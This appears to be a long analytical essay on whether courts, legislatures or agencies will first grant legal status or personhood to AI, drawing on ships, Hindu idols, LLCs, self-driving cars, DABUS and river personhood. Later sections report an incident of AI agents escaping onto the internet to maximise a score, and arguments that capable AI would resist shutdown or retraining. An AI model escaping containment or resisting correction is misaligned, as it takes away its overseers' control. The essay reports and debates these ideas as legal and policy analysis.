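Judges made ships legally liable. They also allowed Hindu idols to own property, sue and be sued. The leading statement of the rule on idols is *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), decided by the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India.

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy man in Calcutta, consecrated an idol in his house before he died in 1846. His adopted son later dedicated a building to it, in a deed that forbade anyone to remove the idol unless the family provided another building of at least equal value. By the 1910s, three grandsons were each conducting the worship for a year in turn. When one of them wanted to move the idol to his own house for his year, as he had done before, another objected, citing the deed.

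One lawyer in the case argued that the idol was family property, and said under questioning that the adopted son could have thrown it into the river. The judges rejected this, holding that the idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, and that the deed had given it the building. A human manager, the *shebait*, looked after its interests, with powers like those of the manager of a child's estate. The Privy Council said that the idol's will about where it should live deserved respect, and that the *shebait* expressed that will as long as he acted consistently with proper worship.

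But each grandson had his own interest in the outcome, and nobody had spoken for the idol alone. The judges sent the case back to Calcutta for the court there to appoint a disinterested person to represent the idol. They also wanted the women of the family to join the case, because the women had a right to take part in the worship but no say in managing it.

An idol in this position can own property and sue, so an AI system with the same status would meet the criterion for personhood of the system itself. Because courts rather than a legislature had recognised the idol, it is a better precedent than the ships for someone who thinks a court will be first to grant personhood. It also provides a model for Forrest's guardian. A developer would often be a poor choice to represent its own system, for the same reason that the grandsons were a poor choice to represent the idol.

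The judges in *Mullick*, though, called the doctrine "firmly established" and based it on Hindu religious custom, which Indian courts had long recognised. A large community of worshippers had for generations treated the idol as having a will and a household routine that included meals and changes of clothes, and the courts gave that practice legal effect.

### How far the ship cases go

The ship cases are weaker evidence that courts will act first than they may appear. Marshall and Story were both enforcing acts of Congress that told them to confiscate ships. Story wrote that the piracy act only affirmed the general maritime law, which held ships responsible for their crews' misconduct, but the act was what required forfeiture. *The China* does not have this weakness, because the owners used the New York statute as a defence and the claim did not rest on it. But even in that case, Justices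 Clifford and Field did not need to separate the ship from its owner. They thought that a law requiring a master to pay for a pilot did not force him to give up command of his ship, so an ordinary rule about agents would have produced the same result.

A ship also gained almost nothing from its status. It could lose a case and be auctioned, but it could not own its cargo or sue a ship that hit it. Alexander and colleagues see such actions as a way to reach absent or unknown owners. That does not quite fit *The China*, whose owners were known, appeared in court and would not have been personally liable. The ship's liability can also be explained without treating the ship as a person. A mortgage stays on a house when the owner changes, and the bank can have the house sold even if the new owner borrowed nothing. A maritime lien can work in the same way.

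English judges eventually rejected the idea that the ship is the defendant. The case arose from a fire in one of the holds of the *Indian Grace*, which had loaded munitions in Sweden for delivery to India. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), the cargo's owners sued the shipowners in India over the part of the cargo that never arrived, then brought an *in rem* action in England over damage to the whole cargo. A 1982 act barred anyone from suing the same party twice on the same claim. If the ship was the defendant in England, the two cases had different defendants and the English one could go ahead.

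The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that for the purposes of the act the real defendants were the owners. Casemine's summary lists older decisions that supported this. In *The Dictator* (1892) the court held that an owner who came forward to defend the ship became personally a party, and in *The Tervaete* (1922) the judges described arrest as a way to make owners meet their own liability. It is hard to explain on that theory why someone who buys a ship after a collision may lose it without having been liable for anything. Still, the Lords' decision shows that judges can take back a status that judges gave. The United States kept the older approach, so a ship can be a defendant there even though, for some purposes, British courts treat the owners as the defendants. If a court gave AI systems a status, courts elsewhere might also refuse to follow.

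### What an AI system could offer a judge

Admiralty judges held a ship liable when the person at fault could not pay, the owner was abroad or not responsible, and the ship was valuable and in the harbour. An AI system that causes harm today usually has a developer or user whom the victim can identify and sue. This removes the pressure that led to the ruling in *The China*, which is why Forrest expects courts to look for a responsible human first.

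Her hardest case does have an absent owner. She describes an AI system that runs across many unrelated computers, whose owners may not know it is there, and posts false and damaging claims about people. No one controls it, and a court may be unable to discover who released it. But unlike a ship, the system is not a single object that a court can seize. An officer who seized one computer would leave the other copies running, and selling that computer might not raise much money. Forrest suggests either compulsory registration with a shared insurance fund or a formula that divides the cost among everyone who might be responsible, as in asbestos lawsuits. She presents both as matters for legislation, so she looks to the legislature for help in the case where a court most needs a new defendant.

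A better match for the ship would be an AI agent that trades from a well-funded account for a user nobody can trace. If a bank or exchange held the money, a court could freeze it and use it to pay the agent's victims. Existing actions against property might already allow this, without the judge having to rule that the agent owned the account. Like the arrest of a ship, this would not meet the criterion for personhood.

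The idol's case suggests a different kind of lawsuit, over a gift. Alexander and colleagues ask what will happen when people want to leave an inheritance to a companion robot. If someone left a house to one and named a friend to manage it, the relatives would probably challenge the will, and a judge would have to decide who, if anyone, had inherited. The robot would have a human representative, as in *Mullick*, and the house would be worth suing over. But the judge could give the house to the relatives on the ground that a machine cannot inherit. Unlike the judges in Calcutta and London, she would have no established custom to the contrary, and a final judgment on that ground could make a court the first institution to deny AI personhood.

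## The case for agencies and registries

Officials have to classify new things before anyone sues or legislates over them. A company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel must find out which safety rules apply to it, and anyone who files a patent application must name an inventor. The official who responds has to apply rules written for other things. Once the answer is public, other people plan around it. If legal status usually arises this way, an AI system will first get it from an official processing paperwork, perhaps without meaning to decide its legal status.

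The argument is strongest for functional status, because officials apply rules about roles such as driver and inventor every day. It also suits company shells, since a registrar decides whether to accept a company's filing. It is much weaker for personhood of the AI system itself, because few of the statutes that agencies work under would let an official decide that software can own property.

### A company form that waited for a tax ruling

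The best historical example is the American LLC, although a legislature created it. In the 1970s Hamilton Brothers, a Denver oil exploration company, wanted a type of business that would protect its investors from the firm's debts, as a corporation does, but pay tax as a partnership. Corporations paid tax on their profits and their shareholders paid again, while partners paid only once and could use the early losses from drilling to reduce their own tax bills. According to Hamill's *The Story of LLCs*, the company's adviser Frank Burke drafted a statute for Alaska, where it failed in 1975 and 1976. His allies then took the same text to Wyoming, which passed it in March 1977.

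Over the next decade, fewer than a hundred businesses used the new form, and only Florida copied it. The obstacle was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its regulations listed four features typical of a corporation: limited liability, central management, shares that owners could freely transfer, and a life that did not depend on the owners. A business with three or more of these paid tax as a corporation. Wyoming's drafters had made sure an LLC lacked the last two. All the members had to approve a full transfer of anyone's share, and the company dissolved when a member died or went bankrupt unless all the others agreed to continue.

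The regulations already suggested an answer, but the IRS took more than three years to confirm it, and did so only in a private letter that other taxpayers could not rely on. At about the same time, the IRS proposed taxing every business with limited liability as a corporation, but it withdrew the proposal in 1983 after heavy criticism.

On 2 September 1988 the IRS finally published Revenue Ruling 88-76, which held that a Wyoming LLC was a partnership for tax purposes. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 88-44* (1988), issued the same day, allowed other LLCs to ask for rulings of their own. Hamill counts the state statutes as follows:

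| Year | New LLC statutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1 | 1 |
| 1982 | 1 | 2 |
| 1990 | 2 | 4 |
| 1991 | 4 | 8 |
| 1992 | 10 | 18 |
| 1993 | 18 | 36 |
| 1994 | 12 | 48 |
| 1995–96 | 3 | 51 |

The total of 51 presumably includes the District of Columbia. Businesses took up the LLC after the statutes passed, and the number of LLCs filing federal tax returns rose from 17,000 in 1993 to 809,000 in 2001.

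The IRS influenced what the states enacted as well as when. Its lawyers encouraged people drafting LLC statutes to phone for advice and attended the meetings that produced a model act. State tax offices also faced pressure to follow the IRS. A 1992 request to the Utah State Tax Commission cited the IRS's treatment of a Texas LLC and asked for the same result under Utah tax law. In December 1996 the IRS abandoned the four-part test and began taxing LLCs as partnerships by default.

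The ruling alone probably was not enough. No state acted on it until 1990, and Hamill gives much of the credit for what followed to two lawyers, Barbara Spudis and Bob Keatinge, who led a long campaign through the American Bar Association. Still, a statute that had been nearly useless for eleven years spread across the country within eight years of one agency's decision.

Wyoming's legislature was nevertheless first, because it created the new legal form and the IRS only decided how to tax it. The IRS also did as much to delay the LLC as to spread it. By 1988 investors had lost interest in big independent drilling ventures, so the people who invented the LLC never got to use it. Similarly, a legislature might authorise companies run by AI years before a tax office or bank regulator made them worth forming.

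### Google asks who is driving

In November 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, wrote to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Google was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The federal motor vehicle safety standards referred repeatedly to the "driver", which a regulation defined as the occupant immediately behind the steering control. Google suggested that the agency could treat the rules about drivers as irrelevant to its car, treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver, or treat the software as the driver.

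In its reply of 4 February, NHTSA (2016) identified the software as the car's driver. Nobody inside the car could steer it, so the agency took the driver to be "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" did the steering. It also described the software as an item of motor vehicle equipment.

This did not get Google's car approved, because the company still had to show that its software met standards written for a human body. One standard requires drivers to work the brakes with a foot control, and NHTSA noted that the system had no feet. Another specifies what drivers must be able to see in the mirrors, measured from the position of their eyes. Even where the wording could apply to software, the agency had no test for whether a warning light was "visible" to it, so it would not accept that the car complied. It told Google to apply for exemptions while it considered new rules. In a statement printed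 in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, called the interpretation "significant" but added that manufacturers still had to prove their cars were safe.

The letter had little legal force. NHTSA limited it to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to revoke it. The agency also explained that an interpretation can clarify a regulation but cannot change it.

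### How the agency backed away

The idea spread for a while. In 2018 *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, a policy paper from U.S. DOT, which oversees NHTSA, promised to adapt the terms "driver" and "operator" so they could include an automated system. CCJ's *FMCSA broadens interpretation of 'driver' to more autonomous friendly definition* quoted an official at the federal truck-safety agency who accepted that a vehicle does not always need a human behind the wheel.

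NHTSA then became more cautious. In a notice about testing, NHTSA (2020) rescinded the parts of the 2016 Google letter that had stopped manufacturers from certifying a car the agency could not test. The notice did not reject the idea that software could be a driver. But when NHTSA (2022) updated its rules on protecting passengers, it chose not to change the definition of "driver", because it thought that changing such a basic term needed more research and that the new rules could work without the change. When some people asked it to write "human driver", the agency replied that "human" was superfluous because the definition already referred to an occupant. That reply is hard to reconcile with the Google letter, since software built into a car is not an occupant.

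More recently the agency has avoided the question of who drives a car by asking whether the car has manual controls. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), where ADS means automated driving system, proposes that a car without manual controls need not display which gear it is in. In June 2026 the agency proposed to drop the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brake controls in cars built only for driverless use, according to *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026). A decade earlier the agency had told Google that only a new rule could solve the company's brake problem. The proposed rules would let such cars onto the market without giving the software any status, which weakens the claim that officials have to classify whatever arrives.

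### The states name a driver

Federal agencies regulate the vehicle, while states license drivers and write traffic law. The agency that wrote the Google letter therefore could not decide who breaks the law when a self-driving car speeds. State legislatures took up that question, and several gave the software a legal role.

A Michigan statute of December 2016 treats a driving system that needs no human operator as the driver when determining whether the car obeyed traffic law. Tennessee's 2017 act goes further and treats the system as the driver when determining whether the car's owner is liable for a crash, as long as the system was fully engaged and the owner used it properly. This protects the owner and leaves the victim to pursue the manufacturer. Texas's 2017 act counted the system as licensed to drive but counted its owner as the operator for traffic offences. In 2019 Florida made the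 engaged system the operator, whether or not anyone was in the car.

Unlike the federal letter, these statutes bound courts and police. None of them let the software own money or pay a fine, so they created only functional status.

Whether an agency came first depends on how much legal force a status must have. A published official interpretation that is still in force meets the criterion for functional status. NHTSA's letter qualifies, since the agency does not appear to have withdrawn its reading of "driver", and it preceded Michigan's statute by ten months. But the letter covered a single design, which NHTSA itself later called theoretical, and it did not permit Google to sell any cars. If a status must bind people outside the agency, Michigan's legislature was first. Under either standard, the question is settled for AI drivers in the United States, and a court was not first.

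### An inventor on a form

The other well-known administrative case concerns DABUS, an AI system built by Stephen Thaler, who has applied for patents around the world in its name. In July 2021 South Africa's patent office granted one for a food container based on fractal geometry (IPWatchdog, *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination*, 2021). It lists DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner.

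The office did not explain its decision at the time, according to The Conversation, and many critics assumed it was an oversight. Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* notes that South African law does not define "inventor" and that the office grants any application whose paperwork is in order, without examining the invention.

That explains only part of what happened. The British and European patent offices also looked at Thaler's paperwork before they examined his inventions, and rejected it because the inventor was not human. The South African paperwork may have been defective too. Christopher Mhangwane and David Cochrane, patent attorneys at Spoor & Fisher, note that the country's patent statute refers to the inventor as a "person" and "him". An applicant who is not the inventor must also prove that he acquired the right to apply. The standard form has a clause stating that the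 inventor assigned that right, but it was crossed out on Thaler's form, and the attorneys found no other proof in the file. They concluded that the office should have rejected the application.

Anyone can ask a South African court to revoke the patent, but it was still the exception to a long run of refusals when Mishcon de Reya's *The inventor identity crisis* appeared in September 2025. Perhaps nobody would gain enough from cancelling a patent on a food container to justify paying for a lawsuit.

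The criterion for functional status, read literally, covers this grant, because it registered an AI system in a role reserved for people. But the grant gave DABUS no rights, and the office gave no reasons that other offices could follow. The grant is better evidence that registries make mistakes than that South African law accepts AI inventors. A forecast about a registry should therefore specify in advance whether an unexplained entry counts.

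Sophia's Saudi citizenship has even less legal basis. On 25 October 2017 the moderator of an investment conference in Riyadh told the robot on stage that it had become the first robot to receive Saudi citizenship. The government does not seem to have published a decree, a change to its nationality law or an entry in any register. Without one of these, nobody could enforce the citizenship or challenge it, and it is little help in forecasting what officials will do.

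### Offices that said no

American officials who have carefully considered giving AI a legal status have refused. The US Patent and Trademark Office rejected Thaler's applications in 2020 because the patent statute describes an inventor as an individual. Its 2024 guidance on inventions that people make with AI required a person to have contributed significantly to each part of the invention that the patent would cover. That test came from disputes between joint inventors, so using it risked suggesting that the software was a kind of joint inventor.

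In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance. The replacement treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and the only test is whether a human being conceived the invention. The office also does not let an American application claim the earlier filing date of a foreign one that names an AI system as its only inventor, which limits how much a grant like South Africa's can help an applicant elsewhere.

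The US Copyright Office has taken a similar position. In 2022 it confirmed its refusal to register a picture that Thaler said his software had made without him. In its January 2025 report on AI and copyright, the Office concluded that a work needs a human author and that written prompts alone do not generally give a user enough control to count as the author. It also concluded that Congress did not need to change the law.

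Each office excluded AI only from a single role, which does not amount to denying it personhood. Their guidance directs their own staff and does not bind the courts, so a later head of either office could revise it, as the Patent Office has already done once.

Refusals are also more likely than grants to end up before a judge. Once an agency grants an application, people seldom have a reason to sue, which may be why the South African patent has lasted. A refused applicant usually has a right of appeal. Thaler went to court over refusals in the United States, Britain and Australia, and eventually lost in all three. An agency is therefore better placed to be first to grant AI a narrow status than to be first to deny it one, because a patent office's denial can easily become a court's decision.

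## The case that no one will grant personhood soon

When patent offices refused to list the AI system DABUS as an inventor, the patent system carried on as before. Companies that use AI in research kept naming the scientists who ran it as inventors. People who doubt that AI will soon gain legal personhood expect the same across most of the law, because courts, legislatures and agencies have little reason to create a new kind of legal person when a human or a company can already fill the role.

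This view is about personhood for the AI system itself. Several American states already treat software as the driver of a car, so it would be unreasonable to predict that AI will have no legal status at all. An exclusion law, which declares that AI systems cannot be legal persons, would be consistent with this view.

### A defendant with no money

Under existing law, someone harmed by an AI system can usually sue its developer or user. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense similarly says that the duty to obey the law of war falls on the people who use a weapon, even when the weapon selects its own targets.

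Making an AI system a legal person would add a defendant that might have no assets. Chesterman warns that a manufacturer could then tell victims to claim from the machine. He cites a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who accept that a state could make a machine a legal person but think doing so would be a serious mistake.

Their best example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and which borrowed heavily to support the price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985 and the Council could not pay its debts, so its creditors pursued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled against the creditors because they had made their contracts with the Council, a separate legal person, and had no claim on the governments that created it. Similarly, if an AI with legal personhood harmed people and could not pay them, they could be left with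 no claim on its developer.

A legislature could require developers to fund an account for each AI person, but the money might run out, and a program cannot be imprisoned for failing to pay the rest. Judges sometimes disregard a company's separate legal personality and hold its owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil. They do this rarely, and it works only if there is an owner to hold liable. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better, but the law can require developers to insure, as it does motorists, without making AI a legal person.

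### Rights as a loss of control

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, worries more about control than compensation. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he says that AI systems are not conscious, and that a system trained to believe it might be conscious and to expect rights could be impossible to contain. He describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a test, coordinated through a message board they had built and broke out onto the internet. He asks readers to imagine the same agents convinced that humans had unfairly imprisoned them.

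Much of the essay criticizes Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a document stating that the company is unsure whether Claude has moral status. Suleyman calls this circular because the model is trained on the company's doubts and repeats them, and people then treat the output as evidence. If he is right, a judge could learn very little about whether an AI system is conscious by questioning it.

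A broader working paper by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, released on 2 December 2026, considers natural personhood and then juristic personhood. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

On natural personhood, the paper argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if the leading systems were conscious, the fact that they increasingly work as swarms would make it harder for them to pass the paper's test of a unified, lasting consciousness. If a thousand copies of one model worked on a project for an afternoon and then stopped, it would be hard to say whether they were one person, a thousand or none.

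One objection to juristic personhood for AI is that it would not stay limited. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that people anthropomorphise AI far more easily than they do companies, and that an AI system can argue for its own rights. It can also copy itself, so if AI systems could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. He thinks AI-run companies would be a shortcut to broader rights, because a system in charge of a company could use the rights companies already have, including the right to spend money on elections.

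The history of corporations gives this slippery-slope argument some support, since American courts expanded corporate rights long after legislatures had created the corporate form. But it doesn't show that legal personhood leads to voting rights, because companies still cannot vote after two centuries of favourable rulings.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping natural persons in control of AI systems, registering the systems, and making their decisions readable in court so that nobody can use them to avoid liability. They also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which would make it easier to deny personhood with a clear conscience. However, a register built to control AI systems might also make it easier for a state to introduce the registered AI persons that Leibo and colleagues propose, which Hoel and Aguirre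 do not want.

### Europe's electronic persons

The European Union has tested AI personhood in politics more fully than anyone else. In February 2017 the European Parliament (2017) asked the Commission to propose a law on the legal questions that robots and AI might raise over the next 10 to 15 years. It insisted that victims should not receive less compensation just because a non-human agent had caused the damage. It listed "electronic persons" as one possible solution to consider, along with others such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

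Parliament passed the resolution by a wide margin, but it could only ask the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law. The law firm Dentons explained that the Commission could refuse as long as it gave reasons. According to The Parliament Magazine, a speaker replied that EU legislation on machinery and product safety already applied to robots, which gave the Commission an immediate reason to refuse.

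In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote to the European Commission to oppose legal personhood for robots. They thought its supporters had overestimated what robots could do and were wrong to assume that nobody could prove liability for a robot's actions. They also rejected the available legal models, because treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, and companies and trusts both need human beings to run them. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission also found personhood unnecessary, because existing persons could answer for the harm.

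In October 2020 Parliament reversed itself and adopted a resolution on AI liability stating that AI systems did not need legal personality, since someone had nearly always built, deployed or interfered with a system that caused harm. It asked instead for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, which would let victims recover damages without proving carelessness.

The Commission proposed a weaker measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw even this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on defective products did pass in 2024. It covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

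The European Parliament raised the idea of a legal status for AI, drew wide attention to it and dropped it within four years. No law took effect or was repealed. A forecaster who had treated the 2017 vote as the first step toward a statute would have been badly wrong. The episode is a weaker guide to bodies that can pass their own laws, because members of the European Parliament risked little by asking for a study, whereas a state legislature that votes for a bill may have to deal with the consequences. Still, it suggests that when lawmakers look closely at harm caused by AI, they turn to product law and insurance first.

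### Could rights make humans safer?

The most ambitious reply accepts that AI may be dangerous and treats the danger as a reason to grant it rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future systems at least as capable as humans, with goals that differ from ours. Under present law, such a system would be property. Its owner would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist because either would stop it from achieving its goals, so each side would do better by attacking first.

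Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Some invented numbers show how it works, and how trade could change it:

| Outcome | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 7 each |
| One attacks, the other is peaceful | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side is hostile. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both could have had 3 by staying peaceful. Now suppose peace also lets them trade, which adds 4 to each side's payoff. Attacking a peaceful partner would then mean getting 5 instead of 7.

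Salib and Goldstein want the law to make trade between humans and AI systems possible by letting the systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans might, for example, supply computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they could not enforce an agreement not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Imposing duties on AI systems would not be enough, since a system that expects to be shut down anyway has little to fear from punishment. A right not to be shut down would not be enough alone either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more capable.

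These rights would meet the criterion for personhood of the AI system itself, and nobody would have to decide whether the system was conscious. But with these numbers, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so trade makes peace stable only if each side expects the other to keep it. The gains from trade also have to be large. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to still have something worth buying even if AI becomes better at every task, because AI labour may be too valuable to use for all of them. They concede that conflict could still break out for other reasons.

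A legislature seems unlikely to act on this argument soon. Lawmakers would have to believe that AI systems were powerful enough to threaten humanity and then vote to give them property. Many who believed in the threat would prefer to ban the systems. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) makes a related case for "quasi-rights", but only if developers have no credible way to control systems that can threaten or bargain and continue to deploy them.

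*AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, by Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, addresses Suleyman's fear about control. They argue that even if a future system were a natural person with a right to go on existing, US law would still let the state require an off-switch, because courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others and require fair procedures before the state restricts someone's liberty. The off-switch would suspend the system and store its weights and current state, so that someone could restart it after a safety review. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

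They add that a system with rights might be easier to switch off, because it would have more reason to cooperate. That is speculative, but their legal point that rights need not rule out a mandatory off-switch is persuasive, within limits. A suspension with no end date would be hard to distinguish from deletion, and judges would have to decide how long a suspension could last. The argument also doesn't solve the problem of the defendant with no money.

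### Opposing personhood and expecting it

Most of the critics argue that nobody should make AI systems legal persons, but several of them seem to doubt the forecast that nobody will. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, wants the law to treat AI as a tool, yet thinks that legal rights for AI in some jurisdictions are probably "a matter of time". Hoel expects a substantial push for personhood soon, from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves. Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, worried that people would believe in conscious AI so strongly that they would campaign for its rights and even citizenship.

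These predictions are somewhat less credible because people who campaign against a change have reason to describe it as close. The forecast depends more on whether institutions face pressure that existing law cannot relieve.

Liability gaps would be the most direct source of pressure to grant AI personhood. A run of final judgments in which an AI system had plainly caused harm and no developer, user or insurer had to pay would be evidence of such a gap. Even then, the gap would be a reason to compensate victims, and an AI person could not do that unless someone else funded it. Harm can be difficult to attribute to anyone, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and share prices briefly plunged. But that was because there were too many possible defendants, and adding the programs would not have helped.

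Most commercial demand is for something less than AI personhood. The Future of Life Institute notes that groups such as UFAIR, which campaigns for AI rights, want a "thick" personhood that includes political rights, rather than the "thin" kind that companies have. Businesses might want the thin kind, but a company shell would give them most of the benefit. The dispute between President Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari is about such companies. A better sign of demand for AI personhood would be banks or insurers lobbying to deal with the AI system itself because dealing with a company was not good enough.

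Claims about consciousness are the hardest to weigh, because the belief that AI is conscious could influence politicians long before there was proof. In November 2026, Suleyman said he would change his position if evidence of consciousness emerged, though he thought it would be reckless to build a conscious system (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*).

Even scholars who take AI rights seriously are not pressing for immediate recognition. Alexander and Simon do not seek rights for current systems, and Salib and Goldstein write about systems more capable than today's. This is probably the best evidence that personhood is not imminent, but it may not last long, because both papers' arguments depend on what AI can do rather than on a date. Lawmakers who fear conscious AI can also rule personhood out before AI reaches that point, and Hoel and Aguirre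 count at least four US states that have already done so.

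## What rivers show when both routes are tried

Legislatures created the modern company and judges made ships liable, but neither case shows how the other institution would have handled the same request. Rivers allow a direct comparison. Between 2008 and 2022, a constitutional assembly, two parliaments, several courts and one American city gave rights to rivers, lakes or nature as a whole. In most of these cases, the thing itself became a legal person, or something close to one, with people to speak for it.

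Rivers are also a better match for AI than companies are, in that neither a river nor an AI system has members or shareholders.

### Two parliaments

The Māori tribes (iwi) of the Whanganui River, in New Zealand's North Island, had fought for recognition of their relationship with it since the 1870s, according to a minister quoted by the NZ Herald. In the 1880s the Crown began removing their eel weirs so that steamboats could pass, and some people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown.

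The iwi pursued their claim in the courts from 1938. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* acknowledges that they had to frame it in English terms, as a claim to own the riverbed, although they saw the river as an indivisible whole. Several rulings up to 1954 found that they had held the bed under their own customs in 1840, the year of the Treaty of Waitangi between the Crown and Māori chiefs. But they lost in 1962, when the Court of Appeal decided that ownership of the bed had passed with the land on the banks. Nobody had asked the judges whether the river could be a person, and they did not raise the question themselves.

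The Crown and the iwi eventually negotiated a settlement, signed a deed in August 2014 and took it to Parliament, which passed the act in March 2017. The act made the river a legal person named Te Awa Tupua and gave it the Crown's parts of the riverbed. This probably made agreement easier, because neither side had to concede that the other owned the bed. The settlement also included NZ$80 million in financial redress, NZ$30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and NZ$1 million to set up the legal framework.

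Two people, one nominated by the iwi and one by the government, speak for the river and together hold an office called Te Pou Tupua. *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017) announced that September that Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira would be the first pair. The two can act as landowner for the riverbed and take part in planning decisions, and they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. But the act leaves existing private property and water rights alone, so it took no water from the hydroelectric scheme that diverts the river's headwaters, even though the Crown admitted in the same act that the scheme had caused distress.

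Spain's Parliament moved much faster. Pollution had been damaging the Mar Menor in Murcia, Europe's largest saltwater lagoon, for decades. After thousands of fish died there in 2019, campaigners launched a citizens' initiative, which obliges Parliament to consider a bill if 500,000 people sign it. They collected more than 600,000 signatures, and in September 2022 Parliament made the lagoon and its basin a legal person. Anyone may sue in the lagoon's name and, if they win, recover the full cost of the case.

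Fifty-two members of Parliament from the right-wing party Vox challenged the law, arguing that only human beings, alone or in groups, can have rights and dignity. Spain's constitutional court rejected the challenge by seven votes to five in *Sentencia 142/2024* (2024). The majority reasoned that legal personality is inherently different from human personality, so giving it to a lagoon does not diminish human dignity. It also held that the choice of legal tool belongs to the legislature, and declined to say whether this tool was a good one. Defenders of a Spanish law on AI persons could rely on the second argument only in part, because the court was interpreting a constitutional duty to protect the environment, and the constitution contains no similar duty toward software.

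Organising the lagoon's guardians took longer than passing the law. The 2022 law called for three bodies: a committee of officials and residents, a monitoring commission and a scientific committee. The monitoring commission was supposed to exist within three months, but the government issued the decree regulating all three bodies more than two years later (BOE, 2025). Even then, Lozano Cutanda (2025) argued in *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor* that the law remained uncertain. The five dissenting judges had similarly complained that Parliament had created a new kind of person without properly defining its legal regime.

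### Judges devise a remedy

Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights on 10 November 2016, four months before New Zealand's act. Illegal gold mining had polluted the river with mercury, and in early 2015 Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities, helped by a legal organisation, brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. In *Judgment T-622/16 (The Atrato River Case)* (2016), the court found that the state had failed to protect the communities' own rights, including their rights to life, health, water and food, and it recognised rights for the river as part of the remedy. It ordered the government and the communities to represent the river jointly, with support from a commission of guardians.

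The Indian case began with a complaint that had even less to do with legal personhood. In 2014 Mohammed Salim, a resident of Uttarakhand, complained to the state's High Court about illegal building on public land. He also complained that officials had never set up a legally required board to manage the Ganges (InforMEA, *Mohd Salim v. State of Uttarakhand & others*, 2017). *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities* (Narain, 2017) traces the case back through years of disputes over encroachment. On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's act received royal assent, two judges declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries to be legal persons. They relied on older cases about Hindu idols, the same line of precedent as the Calcutta idol case.

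The judges named three officials as the rivers' guardians, including the state's chief secretary and advocate general. Uttarakhand's government appealed, and Down To Earth reported that it did so partly because flood victims might sue the guardians. On 7 July the Supreme Court of India (2017), in *The State of Uttarakhand & Ors. v. Mohd. Salim & Ors*, suspended the ruling in a two-sentence order that gives no reasons. The order was a stay, which stops a ruling from taking effect while an appeal continues, though many accounts describe it as a reversal.

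On 6 November 2016, Bangladesh's *Daily Star* published satellite pictures of factories and landfill spreading into the Turag, a river near Dhaka. This prompted Human Rights and Peace for Bangladesh, a legal campaign group, to ask the High Court to have the landfill and buildings removed. A magistrate spent six months surveying the riverbanks. In early 2019 the High Court issued 17 directions, listed in the group's *Turag River Case*. One made every river in the country a legal person, and another made the National River Conservation Commission their guardian.

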